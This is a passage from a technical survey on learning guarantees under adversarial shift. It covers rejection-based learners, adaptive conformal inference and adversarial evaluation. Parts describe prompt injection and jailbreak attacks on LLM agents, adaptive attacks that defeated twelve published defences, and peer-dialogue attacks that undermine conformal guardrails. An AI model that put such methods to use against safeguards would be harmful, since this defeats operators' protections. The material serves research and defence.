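Both methods assume that the same rule labels the training and deployment cases, and that this rule belongs to the chosen class. The adversary may show the model any image, but may not change its correct label. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for illegal images, which US law defines by the image itself, though the assumption fails if the law changes. An adversary who adds correctly labelled training cases does no harm, provided the engineer increases the penalty in step 3 to match.

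In one test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, found letters that it misread and repeated them many times in the deployment set. A method that chooses its rejected region without using deployment data cannot detect such a cluster. In another test, they mixed in upper-case letters. A variant of their algorithm that does not use the training labels kept high accuracy, and most of what it rejected was adversarial or upper-case.

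An adversary can still cause rejections, and the people affected may have done nothing unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning when the training data under-represent a group. They cite commercial gender classifiers that were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, and argue that it is better to collect better data than to reject one group more often.

### The cost of computation

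Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on a labelled data set. This is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so no known method is fast on every data set. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids this search by letting the learner reject the whole deployment set. In this framework, called TDS learning, whenever the learner accepts the deployment set, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on that set. The learner must also accept with high probability if the distribution of inputs has not changed.

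One test compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k inputs, such as means and correlations. If the deployment moments are close to the training moments, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses its sign as the answer. Low training error then carries over to deployment because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, and its average depends only on moments. The running time grows as the number of inputs raised to a power proportional to k. This is practical for some classes, but for convex regions any such learner needs time exponential in the number of inputs, whereas ordinary learning takes time exponential only in roughly the square root of that number.

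A method that can reject the whole deployment set gives an adversary an easy way to shut the system down. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that moment matching can reject a deployment set whose total variation distance from the training distribution is far below ε. Their method repeatedly finds and removes regions in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points are outliers. It accepts deployment sets with a moderate shift and yields the first PQ learners that remain feasible with many inputs, for classes such as linear rules and decision trees.

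These fast algorithms assume that the training data follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The proof converts any TDS learner into a PQ learner. When a TDS learner rejects, it has detected some difference between the training and deployment cases, and the conversion amplifies that difference until it identifies regions that contain almost only deployment cases. Without assumptions about the training distribution, the two tasks are therefore equally hard. For linear rules, both are at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (rules of the form "A and B, or C and D"), which is a long-standing open problem.

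Klivans, Patel and colleagues also found that an algorithm can learn linear rules efficiently, with no assumption about either distribution, if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the deployment data. Where a distributional assumption is unavoidable, it concerns the training data, which the engineer can examine, and does not limit the adversary.

### Noisy labels

Real labels contain mistakes, and no rule in the class may fit them perfectly. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extend PQ learning to this situation. They consider the rule with the lowest combined error on training and deployment data, and write λ_train and λ_test for its two error rates. If the learner may reject a share η of cases from the training distribution, its error rate on the deployment distribution, counting only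 accepted cases, is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + e)/η + ε,

where e is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. Suppose all three error rates are 1%. If η is 14%, the bound on errors is 1% + 2%/14%, or about 15%, plus ε. Allowing fewer rejections makes it worse, and at η = 5% it is 41%.

No algorithm can remove this effect entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues found simple examples in which every PQ learner has an error rate or a rejection rate at least on the order of √λ_train, which is 10% when λ_train is 1%. So a small amount of label noise that would hardly matter under a fixed distribution becomes a serious weakness when the adversary can concentrate on the cases where the noise misled the learner.

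### Stopping in the middle of a task

A robot or vehicle takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what happens next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a learner that imitates an expert after the dynamics have changed. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the expert's states in the deployment environment. For a self-driving car, the deployment recordings could be dashcam videos from a new city that do not record the steering. Without the option to stop, even unlimited recordings from the training environment would not be enough to imitate the expert in deployment, because the deployment environment may contain none of the same states.

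The SeqRejectron algorithm first finds all policies in a given class that match every recorded action. It picks one of them to drive and a small set of others as validators. The car follows the driving policy until a validator would act differently, then stops. The algorithm uses the state recordings to choose validators that differ from the driving policy early enough that the car usually stops before it departs from what the expert would have done.

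The guarantee is that the car rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the deployment environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same period. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would need data that grows with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth but still needs a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, a million recordings of each kind give a bound of about 14%, both on the stopping rate in training and on the extra cost as a share of the largest possible cost.

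The main weakness is that the guarantee counts only losses before the car stops. Goel, Pei and Wang describe a car trained on dry roads that meets a blizzard and pulls over, but stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane can cause a crash. The proof also assumes that the state recordings come from the environment where the car will drive. If an adversary ices the road after the expert has driven it, this assumption fails and the proof no longer applies.

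### Correcting the error rate during deployment

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finite test cannot by itself bound a system's behaviour after testing ends if an adversary keeps access to it. Adaptive conformal inference continues to check the system throughout deployment. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from an ordinary conformal predictor with a target miss rate α and let the working miss rate α_t change. After each round the system learns the true answer and updates

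α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. A lower α_t means a higher threshold and wider sets.

If α_t falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so the next round cannot be a miss. If α_t rises above one, the set is empty and the next round must be a miss. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the total change in α_t after T rounds is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Since α_t can't move far, the number of misses can't stray far from αT:

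| misses/T − α | ≤ ( max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ ) / (Tγ).

For γ = 0.01 and a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.91/(0.01T), or 91/T. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.091, so the miss rate is between 0.9% and 19.1%. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.0091, so the miss rate is between 9.1% and 10.9%. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if an adversary picks each case after seeing the current threshold.

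Most of this margin covers the case of too few misses, which is harmless. Too many misses push α_t down from 0.1, but it cannot go below −0.01, so the number of misses can exceed 10% of the rounds by at most 11. There can be at most 111 misses in the first 1,000 rounds and 1,011 in the first 10,000.

The adversary can still make the predictions useless. If it can always produce an error larger than any seen before, it can cause 12 misses in a row at the start, which brings α_t below zero. After that, it can cause a miss about once every ten rounds, and in the other rounds the set includes every possible answer. Long-run coverage is close to 90%, as guaranteed, but no prediction is both correct and informative.

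The method also needs prompt, honest feedback, as does recalibrating a safety classifier on recent cases. A car can measure its stopping distance within seconds, but a hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. If an attacker falsifies the feedback, the bound applies only to the falsified answers.

Adaptive conformal inference works well for changes that nobody designs to cause failure. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. They display results for four, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. On those four, the ordinary method's coverage strayed far from 90%, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than expected from chance alone.

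*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than ordinary coverage, because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by adjusting the step size over time and controlling performance over every interval of a given length. This rules out a long run of good predictions followed by a long run of bad ones, but a single miss can still occur when it would do the most harm.

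### When one error is irreversible

A long-run average is a sensible target if every error does similar, limited harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study errors that nobody can repair, such as a serious medical mistake or a crash. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is therefore the product of the payoffs, whereas the standard objective in online learning is their sum.

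An agent's average payoff can be very different from its chance of avoiding catastrophe. An agent that is perfectly safe in 9,999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in one has an average payoff of 99.99% but no chance of avoiding catastrophe. An agent with a 0.1% risk in every round has an average payoff of 99.9%, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to keep the risk in each round to about 0.0005%.

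Standard online algorithms learn by trying actions and observing the results, which doesn't work if one of those actions is fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They also assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

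Plaut and colleagues prove that when the adversary may choose any environment, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Assuming that the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations doesn't prevent this, because the adversary can keep presenting situations unlike any the agent has asked about.

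The aim becomes achievable if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best possible learner. Even some very simple classes fail this condition. For example, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. An adversary can keep placing obstacles between the longest distance at which the mentor is known to brake and the shortest at which it is known not to, and the learner can be wrong every time.

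A finite VC dimension is enough for such classes only if the adversary chooses the distribution from which each input is drawn and cannot make any input too likely. The second condition caps the distribution's density relative to a uniform distribution, so the guarantee again depends on a budget.

The agent's strategy is to act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies this strategy to environments where actions have permanent effects, and likewise requires the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero, since a low average isn't enough. Both results guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so asking for help does not prevent a crash if a forged camera image would also fool the human mentor.

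## How adversarial tests of a guarantee are designed

A proof can contain a mistake, and its assumptions can be false once the system is in use. In an adversarial test, a tester plays the opponent and searches for a change in the environment that makes the system break its guarantee. The result depends heavily on how well the tester searches, because a weak search makes almost any system look safe.

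### What the tester has to specify

The tester first needs the exact claim, because different claims need different experiments. One counterexample refutes the claim that no transfer above £100 ever goes through. The fairness guarantees of Giguere and colleagues concern the whole procedure of collecting data and training a model, so a tester has to repeat that procedure many times and count the unfair models, rather than test one trained model many times.

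The tester also has to state what the attacker knows and can change. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email. The attacker writes the content of at least one source the agent reads, knows the design of the system and its defences, and can keep revising the attack, but cannot alter the model's weights or the enforcement layer. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone leaks the design.

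The tester next decides how much effort to allow, in queries, computing time or people. Unlike the adversary's budget, this effort is not part of the guarantee and only limits how long the tester searches. A worst-case guarantee must hold against an unlimited search within its declared set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore give their attackers a large amount of computing power. They argue that a defence is not secure in the way encryption is if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

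Testers should also run the same attack against the system without its defence, where it should succeed often. If it fails there too, it is too weak to test the defence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this comparison for its browser extension, using an attacker that combines many known techniques. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The model stopped 92% of attacks on its own, but a reader who saw only the 7.6% might have credited the older safeguards with this.

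Another useful check is to compare the adaptive attack with static ones. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attacks, so a lower success rate for the adaptive attack suggests that the search for attacks was poor. For example, when Narisetty and colleagues tested an enforcement layer, the static attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, but their single hand-written adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

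Finally, the tester compares the measured violation rate with the stated bound. This requires enough trials to distinguish a failed guarantee from chance. Giguere and colleagues ran 25 trials per setting, with unfair models permitted at a rate of 5%. With so few trials, at least four unfair models have to appear before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A procedure with a true rate of 10% would produce four or more only about 24% of the time. With 500 trials, a tester would detect the same excess about 99% of the time. If the measured rate is far below the bound, either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and the tester cannot determine which from the count alone.

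### Attacks inside and outside the declared set

An attack that stays inside the declared set tests the proof and the code. For example, the image classifier has a certified accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. If a tester changes only the colours, in the permitted way, and measures 80% accuracy over many thousands of images, then the proof or the code is wrong. The tester has to enforce the limits exactly, because an attack slightly outside them could look like a refutation. Even rounding the pixel values when saving an image can push a change over a small limit.

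A sticker on a road sign is outside the set of changes the theorem covers, so the theorem remains true even if the sticker fools the classifier. If the sticker does fool it, the operator learns that a cheap and realistic attack works. Realism matters because an attacker can always defeat a system by violating its assumptions. Covering the camera defeats any vision system, for example, but testing this adds little unless the operator had assumed that nobody could reach the camera.

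Some declared sets are so large that an attacker has trouble leaving them. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, allows every possible sequence of cases, so a tester could get outside its assumptions only by falsifying the feedback. With the settings used earlier, it can miss at most 111 times in the first 1,000 rounds, so a tester who counts more than 111 misses in those rounds has found a bug.

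If the tester scores only the guaranteed property, neither kind of attack will reveal that it was the wrong property to guarantee. A system could pass a test for transfers above £100 even if a thousand transfers of £100 emptied the account. The harm is therefore worth measuring separately.

### Methods of searching for failures

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate changes, scores how close each one came to causing a failure, selects the most promising, and uses them to update how it proposes the next batch. The scoring step matters a great deal because it shows the attacker which changes help before any of them succeeds. If a detector's confidence falls from 99% to 80%, for example, the attacker knows that the last change helped, which it could not learn from a result of only "failed" or "did not fail".

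Gradient methods use the network's weights to calculate which small changes to the input would most increase the error. They work well on images, where each pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so the attacker must replace the calculated change with the nearest real token, which is often unreliable. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a passage of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

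Testers who use reinforcement learning train a second model to write attacks, rewarding it when an attack comes close to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues gave this model five tries per session and showed it the system's response and a score after each one. They ran 32 sessions for each case, or 160 tries, and updated the model's weights to favor the tries that scored best.

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of promising attacks and prompts a language model to write variations on them, guided by comments and scores from another model. It does not change the attacker's weights. Both methods can work without access to the target's weights.

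Human testers can notice weaknesses that no scoring function rewards finding, but they are expensive and vary in skill, and their tests are hard to repeat under the same conditions.

For vehicles, robots and industrial controllers, testers usually search for failures in a simulator, sometimes with environments from a generative model. In falsification, they look for a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate a written specification. They typically score each sequence by how close the system comes to a violation, for example by the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian, so the search can make progress before it finds a crash.

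Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learner to control the disturbances and rewards it more for failures that are more probable under a model of the environment. This helps an engineer find how the system is most likely to fail in ordinary use. It is less suitable for finding what an adversary would do, because the reward steers the search away from improbable events, which an adversary has no reason to avoid.

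Rare-event estimation estimates a failure rate instead of searching for an example of failure. One technique, importance sampling, draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then gives each a smaller weight to correct for this. In the earlier example, one of 10,000 equally likely environments always causes failure. A tester who suspects that environment might draw it half the time, so each failure would get a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 failures in 1,000 draws would then give an estimate of 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.01%, which is the correct rate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of draws would probably have found no failures. The estimate is still the rate under the original distribution, not under the adversary's.

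| Method | What the tester needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | The network's weights | A failure exists near a given input |
| Reinforcement learning | Many queries and a reliable score | A failure exists, and an attacker can learn to cause it |
| Evolutionary search | Many queries and a reliable score | A failure exists, without access to the weights |
| Human testers | Skilled people and a usable interface | A person can find a failure |
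| Falsification | A simulator and a written specification | A sequence of events violates the specification in simulation |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and probabilities for the disturbances | A relatively probable route to failure |
| Rare-event estimation | A simulator and probabilities for the disturbances | The failure rate under those probabilities |

The three simulation methods also depend on the simulator's accuracy. A crash in simulation may be impossible on a real road, and an adversary may use a physical effect that the simulator leaves out.

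### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

An October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues is the clearest demonstration of how much the search matters. They attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content its developer has ruled out. The others defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email.

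Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Many had used static sets of attacks from earlier work, and others had run general-purpose search algorithms without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence, using one method from each of four families: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

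| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions, or marks or repeats trusted text | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
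| Secret knowledge | Hides a check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the tasks differed. Comparing the rates with those from static tests is more informative. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign had reported a rate of 2% on the same benchmark. In each case, the success rate rose to at least 95% when only the attacker changed.

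Static tests mislead partly because developers often use known attacks to build the defence. A model trained on a set of attacks may recognise those attacks and little else. Even if the defence was built without the attacks in the test, an attacker can use different kinds of attacks. Static tests are still useful for checking that an update has not made a system vulnerable to old attacks, and detectors that catch only unsophisticated attacks have some practical value, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge.

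The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that would reach an agent through one of its tools, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text if the attack failed. Shorter successful attacks earned more points. The participants defeated every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a subset of scenarios that both methods attempted, evolutionary search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The effort was unequal, since the comparison is between one algorithm and the combined work of hundreds of people. But a developer who had stopped after the automated search would have wrongly counted nearly a third of those scenarios as safe.

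The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because the models that grade such tests can make mistakes. An attacker optimising against an automated grader may find text that scores highly without causing any harm, which would make the defence look weaker than it is. A grader that misses real harm would make the defence look stronger than it is.

Most of the 12 defences came with empirical claims and no proof, so the results refuted the inference from a low success rate on known attacks to safety against new ones, not a theorem. The original MELON paper, however, has "provable" in its title. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and blocks an action if both runs attempt it. This only works if the injected instructions have the same effect in both runs. Search found attacks that acted only in the first run, even when given no information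 about the second. Of the three ways a guarantee can fail, this looks like a false assumption.

### Why failures found by search do not give a failure rate

A search for failures concentrates on cases that are likely to fail, so the number of failures it finds reflects how the search works. Suppose a search finds the one bad environment among 10,000 on its fiftieth try. One failure in 50 tries is a rate of 2%, 200 times the true rate of 0.01%. If the search then tries the same environment repeatedly, the apparent rate approaches 100%. The tester can correct the count with weights only if they know the probability that the search would pick each case.

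The same problem affects conformal prediction. Suppose 20 of the 99 calibration cases in the stopping-distance example come from a search for large errors, and all 20 errors exceed the other 79. The threshold, the 90th smallest error, is one of the errors found by search. The intervals would cover nearly every ordinary case but be needlessly wide. If the engineer instead retrains the model on the failures and then calibrates on those same cases, the model will do better on them than on new cases, so the threshold will be too low and coverage will fall below 90%.

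The remedy is to use separate data for the two purposes. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) does this when deciding whether a learned controller should run an industrial process such as papermaking. In the search phase, a statistical model predicts how safely the controller will behave under different combinations of stress, such as sensor noise and delay. The next simulation tests a combination that is likely to occur in operation and whose predicted score is uncertain and close to the pass mark. A second model uses the results to predict how often the controller will fail.

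In the calibration phase, Jang and colleagues take 500 other controllers and measure how often each one fails in fresh scenarios drawn at random from the declared operating conditions. They don't check predictions against the search simulations, because these over-represent rare stresses and would violate exchangeability. Comparing the measured failure rates with the predictions gives a safety margin. The resulting guarantee is that the chance of approving an unsafe controller, meaning one that fails in more than 5% of scenarios, is at most 10%.

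In simulations, 4.4% of the controllers that the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The 10% bound applies to unsafe approvals as a share of all controllers, including those the method rejected. That share was at most 4.4%, so the bound held comfortably. However, the scenarios came from a fixed mixture of 70% normal and 30% stressed conditions, so the guarantee does not cover an adversary who always chooses the worst stress.

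A search that finds no failures gives no bound either. The 0.3% bound after 1,000 clean runs relied on random draws, whereas a search can take 1,000 clean steps and still miss a failure because it may have started in the wrong place or followed a misleading score. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. Finding no failures amounts to a proof only when the search covers the whole declared set, either by trying every member of a finite set or by using a verifier that bounds the system's output over an entire region.

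### Success over repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works may still be a serious threat if the attacker can repeat it. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from the security company Gray Swan. A single strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, but the success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63.0% after a hundred. Willison, a blogger who transcribed Anthropic's chart, gives rates after a hundred attempts of 92.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 87.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

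If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ. This gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% for a hundred, far above the measured 63.0%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario. The overall success rate after k attempts is then

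1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

where the average E runs over scenarios. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, any variation between scenarios makes its average larger, by Jensen's inequality, and so makes the success rate lower than the simple formula predicts. For example, suppose that 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% are immune. The success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63% after one, ten and a hundred attempts, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so these numbers do not prove that 37% of scenarios are immune.

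A scenario that resists all hundred attempts may still be vulnerable to attacks outside this test. The attacks come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, according to the system card for Opus 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model. Thousands of expert testers had developed attacks against various models, and Gray Swan selected a subset that worked on several of them. The attacks are therefore strong, but nobody tailored them to Opus 4.5. The system card warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will probably do better.

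Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model. Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% figures to Shade's coding test, where the measured rates were much lower. The table includes Shade's results for Opus 4.5 and figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts, and "computer use" means it operates a graphical interface. All the figures in the table are for models without additional safeguards.

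| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking | 0.7% | 28.6% after 200 | 76% |
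| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |

In every row, the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to the risk. The relevant column depends on how many attempts the deployment gives an attacker, and attempts can take little effort. Anthropic notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page.

With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 had no failures in the computer-use test, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks, which is the right response to a perfect score. The test also appears to have had only 14 scenarios, because all its 200-attempt rates are multiples of one-fourteenth. If those were a random sample of the scenarios an operator cares about, zero failures in 14 would give a 95% upper bound of 19% on the share of scenarios in which the model would fail within 200 attempts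 by this attacker.

Results for 2026 models vary widely between tests. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, but that the attack success rate in the computer-use test was 57.1% after 200 attempts, even with safeguards. On the ART benchmark, the attack success rate after 100 attempts was 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 9.6% for its successor, Opus 4.8, according to cozypet, a personal site that discusses the system card. Those rates are far below 63.0%, but the figures may not be directly comparable, because Gray Swan reports one set of ART results for indirect prompt injection alone and another that also includes direct attacks and jailbreaks.

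The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 (mid-2026) in a general Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are treated as a random sample, the result gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of such scenarios that these attacks can break, but the bound does not cover an attacker who invents a new method.

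## Experiments on prediction sets and guardrail classifiers

Unlike the language models in those prompt-injection tests, a conformal predictor comes with a guaranteed failure rate, so researchers can attack its inputs and compare the measured coverage with the guarantee. The result also matters for guardrails, because some systems use prediction sets to decide when to act alone and when to ask a person.

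### Language models that see other models' answers

In some systems, a language model reads other models' answers before giving its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested what happens to coverage if an attacker writes those answers. They used four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and multiple-choice questions from two collections, one on school science and one on common misconceptions.

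The researchers first had the models answer alone. They set a probability threshold so that the prediction sets contained the correct option 90% of the time. Then they asked the same questions with six added lines of invented dialogue, in which named "peers" each gave an answer. The attacker controlled these lines but could not change the question, the model or the threshold.

When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. Coverage stayed above 93% when the peers disagreed or all gave the correct answer. Giving one peer a title such as "lab supervisor" made almost no difference. With a 95% target, unanimously wrong peers reduced coverage to 86.4%. With a 99% target, they had no effect, but only because the sets included nearly every option.

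Individual models differed widely from these averages. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage when all peers gave the same wrong answer was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Qwen and Gemma had been about equally confident when answering alone, but the wrong peers lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 75 percentage points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma. An operator therefore cannot identify a vulnerable model by testing it without peers.

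The theorem behind conformal prediction assumes that the calibration scores and later scores are exchangeable. Its guarantee did not apply here because the calibration scores came from models answering alone and the later scores came from models under pressure.

### Choosing which questions to attack

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities to make a single predictor. For the tenth of questions just above the threshold, where the correct option was only narrowly included in the set, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. Overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. The subgroup figures are rough because each test set held only about 15 such questions and the results varied by about 20 points between random splits of the data.

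Finding exactly those questions requires the answer key, but attackers can do almost as much damage without it. One simulated attacker chose the 10% of questions on which the system's reported confidence was lowest, and coverage on them fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Coverage fell by 38 points when the attacker saw only the sizes of the prediction sets, and by 36 points when the attacker never queried the system and used an outside model to guess which questions were hard. Using the same dialogue on a random 10% of questions lowered coverage on them by only 14 points.

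Overall coverage fell only to 86.0% because the attacker left the other 90% of questions alone. An operator would have to check about 400 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop of that size.

The attack also weakened a guardrail proposed by Wang and colleagues (2026), under which a group of models acts alone if the prediction set contains exactly one answer and otherwise consults a person. Hu and Su applied this rule to the questions on which wrong peers had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong. For 12.1% of these questions, the set contained only the attacker's answer, so the system would have acted on it. The rate for single models ranged from 0.2% for Gemma to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. It reached 71.4% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which was also the most confident model when it answered alone.

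Adaptive prediction sets, another common way of building the sets, reduced this rate to zero. But they nearly always contained all four options, so the guarantee was vacuous.

All these models date from 2024, and the researchers did not attack a deployed system. The strongest current models may resist peer pressure better, but an operator would have to test that.

### Calibrating on attacked data

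One repair is to calibrate on data that include the attack. In Hu and Su's experiment, this restored overall coverage to 90.0% and raised it to 83.9% on the vulnerable tenth of questions. But the prediction sets grew from an average of 2.4 options to 3.1 out of four. Under the guardrail, the system could then act alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack.

In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) trained language models to sort network connections into up to five classes, such as normal traffic and kinds of attack. The target was 95% coverage. Li then randomly altered the features an attacker can control, such as the number of packets sent, by up to 0.15 on a normalised scale. The table shows coverage on the altered traffic for a detector built on LLaMA3-8B.

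| Data set | Calibrated on clean traffic | Clean calibration cases reweighted | Calibrated on altered traffic | True label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% | 32.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% | 14.8% |

Calibration on altered traffic restored coverage on all three data sets but could not restore the detector's ability to tell the classes apart. On HIKARI-2021 the detector still usually ranked the true label first, so most sets contained only one label. On CIC-IDS-2018 it rarely ranked the true label first, and the average set contained 4.2 of the five labels, so an analyst would learn almost nothing from such a set.

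Coverage can also be low for a class that an attacker would exploit, even when overall coverage is high. On HIKARI-2021, coverage for one rare kind of attack was as low as 48%, while overall coverage was close to 95%. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest coverage of any class to 98% but made the prediction sets larger.

All those changes were random. Li next simulated an attacker who tried 20 random changes to each connection within the same limits, queried the detector after each, and kept the one that made the true label look least likely. On CIC-IDS-2018, this reduced the recalibrated detector's coverage to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B. When the attacker picked changes by querying a different classifier, coverage stayed close to 95%. An engineer could recalibrate against the 20-try attack, but the attacker could then try 200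 changes per connection.

### When a weaker attack does more damage

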